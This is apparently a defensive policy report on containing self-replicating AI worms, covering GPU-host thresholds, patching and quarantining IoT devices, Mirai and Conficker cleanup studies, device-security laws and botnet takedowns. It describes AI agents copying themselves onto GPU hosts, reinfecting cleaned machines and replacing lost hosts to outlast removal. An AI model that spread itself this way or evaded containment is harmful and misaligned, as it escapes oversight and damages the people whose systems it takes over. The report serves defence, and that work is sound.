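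Governments would also need to work out who or what was behind an attack. This emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played US officials responding to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

These arguments are convincing about removing every copy, but defenders can stop the spread by keeping R below 1, even if some copies remain. It helps that five companies own most of the computing power and can watch their own data centres.

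Barnett's strongest point is that the absolute number of chips elsewhere matters too. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. If a worm whose model fits on one GPU captured 1% of the capacity outside those five companies and China, it would have the equivalent of about 48,000 H100s, far more than it needs to run.

He recommends that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, encourage those buyers to rent from large data centres instead, and require new chips to report their location. His aim is to keep open the option of restraining AI development, but these policies would also reduce the number of unlisted high-compute hosts. They would not affect chips already sold, and would make universities and hospitals more dependent on a few suppliers.

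### When the list is wrong

If every server on the list is secure but infected cameras still tailor their attacks to each target, the worm is using a source of reasoning that the defenders missed. They can look for it by checking where the cameras send requests.

If the cameras send requests to an address inside the building, a machine is probably missing from the list. If they send requests to an outside address, they are probably using a GPU elsewhere, and blocking that connection may be enough. If they contact only each other, they may be running a model themselves, as Anthropic's TV boxes did, and in that case securing servers can't end the outbreak.

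Even a careful organisation will find it hard to list the privately owned GPUs that connect to its network. An employee's gaming PC may connect every evening, but the company didn't buy it and may have no right to inspect it. The company can still refuse connections from machines it doesn't manage, or restrict them to a few services. Traffic between an office camera and someone's home IP address would be a sign that it needs these restrictions.

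The list also goes out of date as smaller models improve. In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests.

Since January 2026, open-weight models of any size have been an average of four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. After a closed model first manages a new step in copying itself, defenders may therefore have about half a year before an open-weight model can do the same. They probably have longer before a model that fits on a gaming graphics card can do it.

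Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that in roughly 18 months a 32 GB gaming card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, which directed Anthropic's test worm. This is one practitioner's guess, but a defender who checks the threshold only every few years could easily miss such a change. Checking it whenever a smaller open-weight model completes the replication steps in a published test would be safer.

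Lowering the GPU memory threshold can greatly increase the number of hosts to protect. Suppose a company has 20 servers with 80 GB GPUs and 300 design workstations with 16 GB cards. Lowering the threshold from 80 GB to 16 GB raises the number of machines to protect from 20 to 320. Some of the workstations will be laptops that people take home every night, and all of them have users who install software, open attachments and postpone updates, so securing them is much more like ordinary patching than guarding a server room.

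## Patching and cleaning the low-power majority

If a worm can spread from camera to camera on its own, securing every GPU server won't end the outbreak, so defenders also have to protect some of the weak devices. In the version of the invented network where each infected camera infects 1.2 others, they had to protect 1,651 of the 9,900 cameras.

### Four things to do with a weak device

People often use "patching" to mean four different measures, one of which does not prevent the worm from reinfecting the device.

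| Measure | What it involves | Can the worm come back? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a flaw | Installing the maker's fix | Not through that flaw, but possibly through another |
| Changing weak credentials | Replacing a factory-set or easily guessed password | Not by guessing the password, but possibly through a software flaw |
| Cleaning | Removing the worm with a restart, a reset or security software | Yes, the same way as before |
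| Removing an unsupported device | Disconnecting a device that no longer gets updates | Not while the device stays disconnected |

In a lab test, cleaning infected devices achieved little by itself. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues infected seven household devices with Mirai, malware that took over cameras, routers and video recorders, largely by trying factory-set passwords. Mirai runs in a device's working memory, so a restart removes it. The researchers restarted the devices, reconnected them to the internet without changing anything else, and timed how long they stayed clean. The router lasted an average of 1 minute 50 seconds, and six of the seven devices caught Mirai again within an hour.

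Owners should change the password before restarting the device, because they may have less than two minutes to do so afterward. A factory reset can make things worse by restoring the original password.

### What happens when a provider cuts customers off

Someone has to get owners to take these steps, because most owners of infected devices don't know the devices are infected. Only their internet provider can connect an infected address to a customer. Çetin and colleagues found that more than 87% of the addresses showing Mirai activity were on consumer broadband networks.

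They worked with a European provider that quarantines customers in a "walled garden". A quarantined customer can reach only 41 approved sites, such as online banks and security companies, and any other page leads to a notice about the infection. Customers can release themselves by describing on a form what they did about the infection.

From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email, or no notice for two weeks. They counted a customer as clean only if no sign of Mirai reappeared in the three weeks after that. They also tracked 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier with less clear instructions, and customers on two other networks where the provider sent no notices.

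| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, original instructions | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| No notice, cheaper consumer brand | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| No notice, business customers | 62 | 58% (55% in the paper's text) | 198 hours |

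The 92% is less impressive given that 74% of customers got rid of Mirai without hearing from anyone. Email made no measurable difference, and only half of the emailed customers whom researchers later interviewed remembered getting the message. Quarantine clearly shortened infections. It also limits the damage in the meantime, because a quarantined camera can't attack machines elsewhere on the internet. If the camera relied on a remote GPU for its reasoning, quarantine would cut that connection too.

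Restarts probably explain much of the unprompted recovery. People switch home devices off and on, which clears Mirai. Infections in businesses lasted three times as long, perhaps because businesses tend to leave their equipment running, so a company can't count on its cameras recovering by themselves.

Few devices caught Mirai again, which is harder to explain. Only five of the 97 customers in the earlier group showed signs of it in the following five months, although the lab devices had been infected within minutes. Most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory, so the low reinfection rate can't be credited to quarantine.

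Of 60 interviewed customers who remembered reading the notice, 22 said they had disconnected a device, 22 had changed a password and 23 had reset something. Only one mentioned updating a device's software. In their messages to the provider, about a third of quarantined customers said they had run antivirus software on a PC, which does nothing for an infected camera. Most of them still got rid of Mirai within two weeks. Owners can evidently remove an infection without understanding the problem, most easily by unplugging the device.

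Quarantine works only on the infections a provider knows about. This provider relied on daily reports from Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks compromised machines. On a typical day, those reports included only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers saw by monitoring unused parts of the internet. If quarantine immediately stopped all spread from the devices it caught, catching a tenth of them would lower the 1.2 in the invented network to 1.08, and the worm would keep growing. The provider would have to catch more than a sixth to make the worm shrink. It might manage that over several days, since a device that stays infected longer has more chances to appear in a report.

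The other limit is cost. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with 7.5% of those who got only an email. Some ran small businesses from home and lost income, and a few threatened to leave. The provider pays for this, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Çetin and colleagues report that only a fraction of providers had a walled garden, and suggest that governments may have to make providers legally responsible for acting.

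Quarantine can also get owners to fix a vulnerability before anything exploits it. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) examined customers whose devices ran services that attackers could misuse to flood other networks with traffic. Of the customers in quarantine, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who received an email and just over half of those who heard nothing. Some of the customers who heard nothing were probably counted as having fixed the problem without doing anything, because many of the exposed services were online only briefly.

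With ordinary malware, some customers end up in quarantine repeatedly. Çetin, Altena and colleagues studied 1,736 quarantines at one provider over seven months in 2017. These quarantines involved 1,208 customers, an average of 1.4 per customer. Customers could easily release themselves the first two times, whether or not they had fixed anything.

### Conficker after six years

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, is a much less encouraging case. Microsoft had already patched the flaw the worm used, but a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then the worm's creators had added other ways to spread, including infected USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords, so the patch alone no longer protected a machine.

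A group of companies and researchers soon took over most of the web addresses through which Conficker received instructions, and its creators eventually abandoned it. The infected machines kept contacting those addresses, which gave researchers an unusually long record of how quickly people clean their computers when attackers aren't trying to keep them infected. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analysed this record for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014.

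Conficker infections didn't peak until around the end of 2010, two years after the patch. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country, by about 23% in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest. At 37% a year, infections take about 18 months to halve and five years to fall by 90%. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

Several countries had set up national centres to help providers notify and assist infected customers. Asghari and colleagues compared countries that had leading programmes, including Germany, Japan and Australia, with the rest and found no visible effect on how fast Conficker grew, how far it spread or how quickly it declined. Providers may have ignored Conficker because its creators no longer controlled it. That would probably have been a mistake, because a machine with Conficker is also open to other malware. About 15% of the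 addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet of the time, also showed signs of Conficker. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared addresses day by day, which reduces errors from machines changing address.

In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected. People were replacing old computers faster than anyone was cleaning the infected ones, and owners of infected machines seem to have upgraded more slowly than average.

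The Mirai and Conficker figures are not directly comparable, because the Mirai study followed individual customers while the Conficker study counted all infected machines, including new infections. Mirai is also easier to remove, because it disappears when a device restarts, whereas Conficker stayed on the computer and switched off Windows updates and security software. Çetin and colleagues expected cleanup rates to fall as malware for small devices became able to survive a restart. Defenders shouldn't assume that an AI worm will be as easy to remove as Mirai.

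Asghari and colleagues conclude that security updates should install automatically, including on unlicensed software. Countries with a lot of unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user at the peak as countries with little, after allowing for differences in technological development. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn updates off because they fear an update will disable their copy.

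### How quickly patches reach machines

Owners of mainstream software have become much faster at patching. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, collects the available figures. Between 2008 and 2014, it took about 100 days for half of users to install a patch. In 2021, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers, owners patched 80% of the servers within 10 days and more than 92% within 23. The median time to fix serious flaws found by security testers whom companies hire to attack their systems fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in 2025.

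Attackers may have become even faster. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model wrote demonstration exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong with the old version, so every machine is at greater risk between the patch's release and its installation. If that period lasts 37 days, an attacker with such a model has almost all of that time to attack.

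Halstead and Righetti expect AI to speed up writing patches more than installing them. For widely used software, they guess that 90% of machines now get a patch within two weeks to three months, though they found little recent data.

None of these figures covers cameras or TV boxes, which probably do far worse. One sign of this is that only one owner in 60 mentioned a software update in the Mirai interviews, though the notice had asked for new passwords and restarts rather than updates. Many older devices have no update to install. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were taking over routers their makers no longer supported, and it advised owners to replace them. The realistic choice for such a device is to disconnect it or put it on a part of the network where it can reach almost nothing.

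### Does an adaptive worm make patching futile?

Tom Vazdar argued against relying on patches because an AI worm reasons. "Patch one hole, and it finds another," he told Live Science. This can happen even without AI. Conficker's creators, for example, gave the worm new routes into machines that had the patch. But each fix still leaves a worm with fewer routes, and the value of the fix depends on how many weaknesses remain.

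If the worm has an independent 40% chance of getting in through each weakness, a host with n weaknesses has a 1 − 0.6ⁿ chance of being infected.

| Weaknesses on the host | Chance of infection | Chance after closing one | Reduction in infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% | 38% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% | 18% |
| 5 | 92% | 87% | 6% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 0.4% |

Vazdar is nearly right about the last row, because one patch does almost nothing on a neglected device with ten weaknesses. On a device with only two, however, one patch prevents more than a third of infections. If every host had two weaknesses and R were 1.5, closing one on each would lower R to 0.94 and end the outbreak. If every host had five, defenders would have to close four on each to bring the same worm's R below 1.

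When a worm has many ways to infect a device, defenders with limited time do better to fix every weakness on one device before starting the next. Suppose a team can make 5,000 fixes on a network of 5,000 cameras with five weaknesses each. Fixing one weakness on every camera lowers the average chance of infection from 92% to 87%. Fixing all five on 1,000 cameras lowers it to 74%, because those 1,000 can no longer catch the worm. Disconnecting a device with ten weaknesses protects it as well as ten patches would. Against a worm like WannaCry, which used one flaw, making one fix on every camera would be far better, provided that each fix closed that flaw.

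The calculation leaves out the fact that weaknesses are rarely independent. A neglectful owner tends to leave several open, and a worm that is good at one kind of attack may be good at others. The calculation also leaves out the time that attempts take and the attention they can attract. If a host has no easy way in, the worm uses up reasoning on it that could have gone to another target. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that even basic monitoring could flag some of the worm's scanning and repeated attempts. Closing the easy routes gives that monitoring more of this activity to detect.

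A device doesn't have to be free of weaknesses to avoid infection. The only device in the Mirai lab test that wasn't reinfected was a camera that still had its factory settings. It refused all logins for 30 minutes after a failed one, which kept Mirai out for the full 48-hour test. This evidence comes from only one camera and one unsophisticated worm.

The Toronto experiment gives little support to the claim that patching is futile. The worm correctly identified only about one vulnerability per host. That figure would probably be higher if most machines had several, though the worm may have stopped looking once it found one. Nobody has published a run in which researchers patched some of the vulnerabilities and released the worm again. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap and would show how much each fix helps.

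### Flaws in software that everyone uses

Halstead and Righetti studied worms that destroy or encrypt data on a huge number of machines, as WannaCry did. This different danger leads to different priorities for patching. They conclude that the main obstacle to building such a worm is the need for what they call an elite exploit, which works on software installed on more than 10 million machines, needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code remotely, and gives at least administrator-level control of the machine.

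Their main historical evidence comes from WannaCry and NotPetya, the only two major worms since 2009 in the data set they use. Both appeared within about two months of a leak of such exploits from the US National Security Agency. The agency's analysts had reportedly spent almost a year on the exploit that both worms used. The other components were cheap or free. Writing a working worm still took skill, and WannaCry contained many errors even though state hackers wrote it.

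To estimate the risk, they invited 33 people to take a survey. Eight security experts and 13 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, replied in the first round. Four experts and 13 superforecasters replied in the second. They asked respondents to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. In that scenario, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, 3.5 times the estimate without such AI. The median superforecaster said 15%, a threefold increase. With so few respondents, the direction of the change is more informative than the numbers.

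The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti warn that newer models have made it out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The median expert expected AI to reach the survey's threshold in the early 2030s, a forecast Halstead and Righetti now call conservative. They add that an openly available model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, might already meet the threshold. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, and such a model could be available soon, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag.

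The report compares exploits with the other work of making a traditional worm, which carries no language model and so needs no GPUs. It explicitly leaves out worms that can change their own code after release. The comparison therefore doesn't show that exploits matter more than computing power for the kind of worm the Toronto group built.

| | Data-destroying worm in the GovAI report | AI worm like the Toronto prototype |
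|---|---|---|
| Way in | One powerful exploit for very common software | Whichever known weakness a host has |
| What is scarce | The exploit | Machines that can run the model |
| Effect of one patch | Can protect every machine that installs it | Closes one of several routes |
| Best use of patching | Get one fix onto millions of machines quickly | Close all the weaknesses on each host |
| Would protecting GPU servers stop it? | No | Yes, if weak devices can't spread it alone |

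The GovAI report gives defenders good reason to patch operating systems and other very common software first, with automatic updates switched on, because one fix there removes a flaw that a worm could use on millions of machines. It gives them less reason to spend money on securing an obscure camera, since few camera models are common enough to meet the report's definition. But Halstead and Righetti also mention that a worm might do similar damage by combining several weaker exploits, and securing the obscure camera would matter more against that threat.

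A patch can't help until somebody has found the flaw and written the fix. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to raise the risk from worms for about two weeks to three months after the release of a more capable model, while users are still installing fixes. After 6 to 12 months, defenders may start to benefit from new software that developers have already checked with AI, but a TV box that never gets new software won't.

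### What manufacturers now have to do

The UK's product security rules, made under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, shift some of this work from owners to manufacturers. The rules have applied since 29 April 2024 to most consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network. Manufacturers may no longer ship devices with a shared or easily guessed default password, the weakness that Mirai relied on most. They must also tell people how to report security problems and publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The rules don't say how long that period has to be, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a very short one.

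The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further but takes effect in stages. It became law on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting any flaw in their products, including products already on the market.

The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. They will also have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Where practical, updates must install automatically unless the user opts out, which is close to what Asghari and colleagues recommended after Conficker.

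Both laws leave gaps for the hospital with 5,000 small devices. They exempt most medical devices, which come under separate rules. Neither requires an owner to install an update or to disconnect a device after support ends. The EU's main requirements also won't cover products on the market before December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them later. A camera that the hospital buys in 2027 and keeps for ten years might therefore never come under those requirements.

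## Dismantling a worm that is already spreading

Patching keeps a worm off machines it hasn't reached yet. Once a worm has infected thousands of machines, defenders can also try to disable it centrally, without waiting for each owner to act. Nobody has had to do this to an AI worm, but police and security companies have been doing it to botnets for more than 15 years. They usually go after the command servers, the few machines that a botnet's operators use to send instructions to all the others. GPU hosts look like similar targets, since they are also scarce and weaker machines also depend on them.

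### Ways to disable a botnet

| Measure | What defenders do | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing command servers | Police take over the operators' servers and web domains | The malware on every device |
| Blocking traffic | A network company discards traffic to and from the command servers | The malware, and the servers themselves |
| Sinkholing | Defenders redirect infected machines to a server of their own | The malware, though defenders can now see which machines have it |
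| Remote cleaning | Police send infected machines an instruction that removes or disables the malware | The weakness that let it in |
| Arrest | Police detain the operators | The malware, its source code and any operators still free |

Only remote cleaning removes infections directly. Police need a court's permission for it because it changes victims' computers. An early case was Coreflood, a program that stole banking details. According to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011), the FBI seized Coreflood's servers in April 2011 and replaced them with servers that sent infected machines a command to disable the program. In August 2023 the FBI deleted another program, Qakbot, from victims' computers under a court order. The Qakbot operators' database listed more than 700,000 infections over four years, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *News & Insights* (2026), but that is not the number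 of machines the FBI cleaned.

Sinkholing can indirectly get infected machines cleaned, though their owners still have to do the cleaning. NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cyber security centre, explains that national response teams receive sinkhole data for this purpose.

A takedown can be called a success if the operators lose control of the infected machines, if victims suffer fewer attacks, or if fewer machines are infected. Stopping a worm requires reducing the number of infected machines, the result that police and security companies report least often.

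### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The largest recent takedown targeted four botnets made up mostly of cameras, routers, video recorders and TV boxes. Their operators rented them out for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. Aisuru, the oldest of the four, appeared in late 2024. It expanded after authorities disrupted a rival called Rapper Bot in August 2025, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026). Two months later, its operators used it to start Kimwolf, which also infected devices that a home router would normally shield.

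The US network company Lumen began blocking traffic to the command servers of the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets in early October 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that Lumen had blocked more than 550 of them, roughly five a day. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that the operators adapted and were running again within hours. Kimwolf had about 800,000 devices by mid-October, and CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* reports that it had more than two million by January.

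Kimwolf more than doubled in size while Lumen was blocking its servers. It might have grown faster without the blocking, but there is no control case to test this.

Closing the security hole seems to have slowed the spread more than blocking command servers did. On 2 January 2026 the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness that Kimwolf was exploiting. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the disclosure curbed Kimwolf's growth somewhat, although several other botnets soon began spreading in a similar way. One case with no comparison group is weak evidence, but the result matches what the formula for R predicts, because blocking a command server doesn't change the number of vulnerable devices.

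On 19 March 2026 the authorities seized US-registered domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure belonging to the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Canadian and German police took action against suspected operators at the same time. Together the four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The department said the operation was meant to disrupt the botnets' communications, prevent further infections and limit future attacks. It did not announce any effort to clean the devices, so most of them probably stayed infected until their owners acted or a restart cleared the malware.

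They also remained vulnerable to the next botnet. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) notes that Nokia researchers had described one the day before the seizures. It had already infected tens of thousands of TV boxes and was removing other botnets' malware from them.

On 20 May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that police had searched his home on the day of the seizures. Kimwolf seems to have survived both the seizures and the arrest. According to CyberScoop, researchers at Palo Alto Networks described a version in August that had been active since February and was still running.

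### What happened to the attacks

Cloudflare, which shields websites from DDoS attacks, counts the attacks on its network that exceed one terabit per second, which are among the largest ever recorded. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026) gives the figure for late 2025.

| Quarter | Attacks above 1 terabit per second | Action against the botnets |
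|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 219 | Lumen blocks command servers |
| January to March 2026 | 130 | Blocking continues, and police seize infrastructure on 19 March |
| April to June 2026 | 805 | Police arrest the alleged Kimwolf operator on 20 May |
| July to September 2026 | 251 | |

The number of very large attacks rose sixfold in the quarter after the seizures and then fell by 69%. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) calls the fall "possibly a reflection" of the action against the four botnets. The timing makes that doubtful, because the fall began only after three months of far more attacks. Even after the fall, the count was nearly double what it had been before the sixfold rise.

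Other events could also explain the fall. Total attack traffic peaked in April and then declined. Cloudflare (2026) suggests in its report on the first half of the year that Operation PowerOFF may have contributed. In that operation against DDoS-for-hire services, 21 countries took down 53 domains and made four arrests. The May arrest may also have contributed.

Other companies' counts don't settle whether the takedown reduced attacks. The security company Netscout recorded 9.1 million DDoS attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier, and its count of the largest attacks rose by 1,286%. *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (Pogorelec, 2026) attributes much of the growth to operators associated with Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and their successors. However, half of that period came before the seizures. Link11 recorded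 42% fewer attacks on European organisations over the same six months, though the strongest set new records, according to *'Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control'* (Woollacott, 2026). In Russia the takedown brought no improvement, according to *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (CNews, 2026).

Attack counts are a poor measure of how many devices are infected. Of the botnets with a known device count, Kimwolf had by far the most devices, yet it issued only about 25,000 of the four botnets' roughly 316,000 attack commands (8%). Operators who lose half their devices can still attack as often with the rest. According to Pogorelec, large attacks need fewer devices than they used to.

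No one appears to have published a count of how many of the three million devices were still infected a month or six months after the seizures. Similar devices remain in criminal use. On 2 November 2026, Google said that it and its partners had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Those boxes were sold with the malicious software already installed, so patching by their owners would not have kept it out.

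### Sality had no command servers to seize

Machines infected with Sality, a botnet dating from 2003, passed instructions directly to one another, so there was no central server to seize. This helped the network survive exceptionally long. It infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years, according to CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*.

On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with police and the Shadowserver Foundation, cut Sality's operator off from the more than 15,000 machines still infected. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that the defenders dealt first with the publicly reachable machines through which the others communicated, and redirected infected machines to sinkholes. Authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania also acted against web domains connected with Sality, according to the U.S.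 Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

The operation shows that defenders can take down a network with no central point. But it exploited particular weaknesses in software that had hardly changed in 20 years, so it is weak evidence of how a newer network would fare. CrowdStrike had done something similar in 2017 to a botnet called Kelihos, whose operator the police arrested at about the same time. According to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*, he had also run its two predecessors. That is a good reason to arrest operators as well as disable their botnets, but Sality's operator apparently remains free.

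Cutting off Sality's operator also doesn't remove the malware. CrowdStrike warns that it is still active on infected machines and that owners need to remove it. Sality spread through shared folders and removable drives without its operator's help, so it may still be able to spread. Conficker kept infecting machines for years after its creators had abandoned it. Shadowserver is now working with internet providers to notify Sality's victims. Its sinkhole counts should eventually show whether infections are falling, but three months is too soon to tell.

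### Emotet's return

The police went further with Emotet, a botnet that spread mainly through email and whose operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries took control of its servers. They redirected the infected computers to police servers and used those to send an update that removed Emotet in April.

Emotet came back in November 2021, even though its operators had lost control of it, its emails had stopped, and the police had cleaned the machines that received their update. Another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version of Emotet on computers that TrickBot already controlled, so Emotet gained new hosts without having to infect them by email.

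Sality's operator lost control of machines that are still infected. Emotet's operators also lost their infected machines, but some of the operators evidently kept the software and contacts they needed to start again. Kimwolf started with machines from an existing botnet. Machines that criminals already control are an easy place to release an AI worm again, which is a reason to clean up ordinary malware while removing the worm.

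### How long takedowns last

Individual cases can mislead because dramatic successes and failures get the most attention. In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) tried to assess takedowns more systematically by analysing 45 active botnets. They complained that most takedowns by private companies were ad hoc. According to The Register's summary of their findings (2013), some takedowns worked, others had no significant long-term effect, and botnets with a second means of communication were much harder to disable. Blocking most of a botnet's channels may therefore achieve little if one still works.

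Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied one campaign in much more detail. The campaign targeted booters, which are websites where customers with little technical skill can pay for DDoS attacks. The researchers combined millions of attack records with data on visits to the websites that police had seized.

| | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
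| Domains seized | 49 | 13 |
| Sites that returned | More than half | All |
| Median time to return | One day | Two days |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20% to 40% fewer | Minimal |

The campaign's effect on attacks lasted at most about six weeks. Sites that returned under new addresses had 80% to 90% fewer visitors, and some operators left the market, but customers could still buy attacks elsewhere.

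Persuasion may work better than seizure in this market. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier British campaign that spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. A warning might discourage a criminal from releasing an AI worm, but it can't affect copies already spreading.

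A booter is a business with a website, and its owner can restore it by registering a new domain. So the six-week figure measures how quickly people rebuild a service rather than how quickly infections grow back.

The evidence on arrests is mixed. Vu and colleagues think that arresting individuals may do little in a market like this, since it helps their competitors. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers, expected the arrest of the alleged developer of the program VenomRAT to bring a lasting decline, but it also reported the return of Latrodectus, which police had targeted earlier. Arrests probably work best where one person has skills that are hard to replace.

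Repeated action against the same malware seems to be normal. Police targeted StealC, a program that steals passwords, in June 2026 and again in November. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) found that Moobot was still active more than two years after a court-authorised operation against it in early 2024. Defenders can sometimes block a botnet as its operators rebuild it. When the operators of KV-botnet, which served hackers working for the Chinese state, tried to do this, Lumen watched the new servers appear and blocked them in January 2024 (Lumen, *KV-botnet*).

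| Action | Did operators lose control? | Did attacks fall? | Did infections fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Aisuru and Kimwolf servers | For hours at a time | Unclear | No, Kimwolf kept growing |
| March 2026 seizures | Not permanently, at least for Kimwolf | They rose, then fell | No published count |
| Sality | Yes | No published count | Too early to say |
| Emotet | Yes, for about ten months | Yes, until it returned | Yes, until it returned |
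| First wave against booters | Briefly | Yes, for up to six weeks | Doesn't apply |

### Is a GPU host like a command server?

Command servers and GPU hosts do different jobs, and the differences affect how well a takedown would work.

| | Command server | GPU host in a worm like the Toronto prototype |
|---|---|---|
| What it supplies | The operators' instructions | The reasoning behind each attack |
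| What can replace it | Almost any computer on the internet | Another machine that can run the model |
| Who arranges the replacement | A person | Any copy of the worm that still has access to reasoning |
| What devices can do without it | Often continue to spread | Nothing new, if they have no other source of reasoning |
| Who owns it | The criminals, or a company they rent from | Usually a victim |

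Several of these differences favour the defender. Kimwolf's operators could replace a blocked server within hours because almost any rented computer would do. A worm can replace a GPU host only by finding another vulnerable one, and defenders can make those scarcer by securing GPU hosts that are not yet infected. The owners of infected hosts also want the worm gone, and they need no warrant to disconnect their own machines. If a hospital disconnects its 20 GPU servers, the attacker cannot rent replacements inside the hospital.

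The most important difference is that Sality's infected machines could still infect others after losing their operator, whereas removing all the GPU hosts that the Toronto worm can reach would leave its other copies unable to attack. The disappointing record of botnet takedowns may therefore understate what removing GPU hosts could achieve.

But "all" is a demanding condition, because the Toronto design has no single machine whose removal would stop the worm, even though the test version relied on one. Any surviving copy can replace a lost GPU host by infecting another, at any hour and without a person having to notice the loss. In this respect the worm is more like Sality than Kimwolf, since defenders against Sality had to deal with a network of machines that could stand in for one another. The comparison offers only limited comfort, because Sality's relays passed on messages and did no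 reasoning.

A criminal could also pay for a GPU server to do the worm's reasoning. That machine would in effect be a command server, and Lumen's experience with Kimwolf suggests that blocking it might pause the worm for only a few hours.

Takedown records show that people rebuild botnets quickly when rebuilding is cheap, that partial blocking often fails, and that devices stay infected after a botnet's operators have gone. We can't use these records to estimate how fast an AI worm would recapture GPU hosts, or what share of those hosts defenders would have to remove. Nothing in these studies suggests that any of the botnets needed scarce hardware to spread. Arrests are even less informative about AI worms, since a worm can continue without the person who released it.

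### Missing one server

An invented example shows why closing the security hole matters as well as removing the worm. Suppose a worm has captured all 100 GPU servers on a network, and each can do the reasoning for 30 new infections a day. About 900 cameras are still uninfected. Defenders clean 99 of the servers and put them back online without closing the hole. They miss the last server, which keeps choosing targets at random from the vulnerable machines.

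| Day | New infections if the 99 servers are still vulnerable | New infections if defenders have closed the hole on all 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | About 120 | 30 |
| 3 | About 470 | 30 |
| Total | About 620 | 90 |

If the hole is still open, about three of the 30 machines infected on the first day are servers. Each can do enough reasoning for another 30 infections a day, and by the end of the third day the worm has about 63 servers again. If defenders have closed the hole, the worm can infect only cameras, and its supply of reasoning never grows, so defenders have time to find the server they missed.

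The example assumes that a captured server starts work the next day and that only reasoning limits the spread. A real worm would probably be slower, since even the Toronto prototype often failed to set up its model on a GPU host. The difference between the two columns would still appear, but later.

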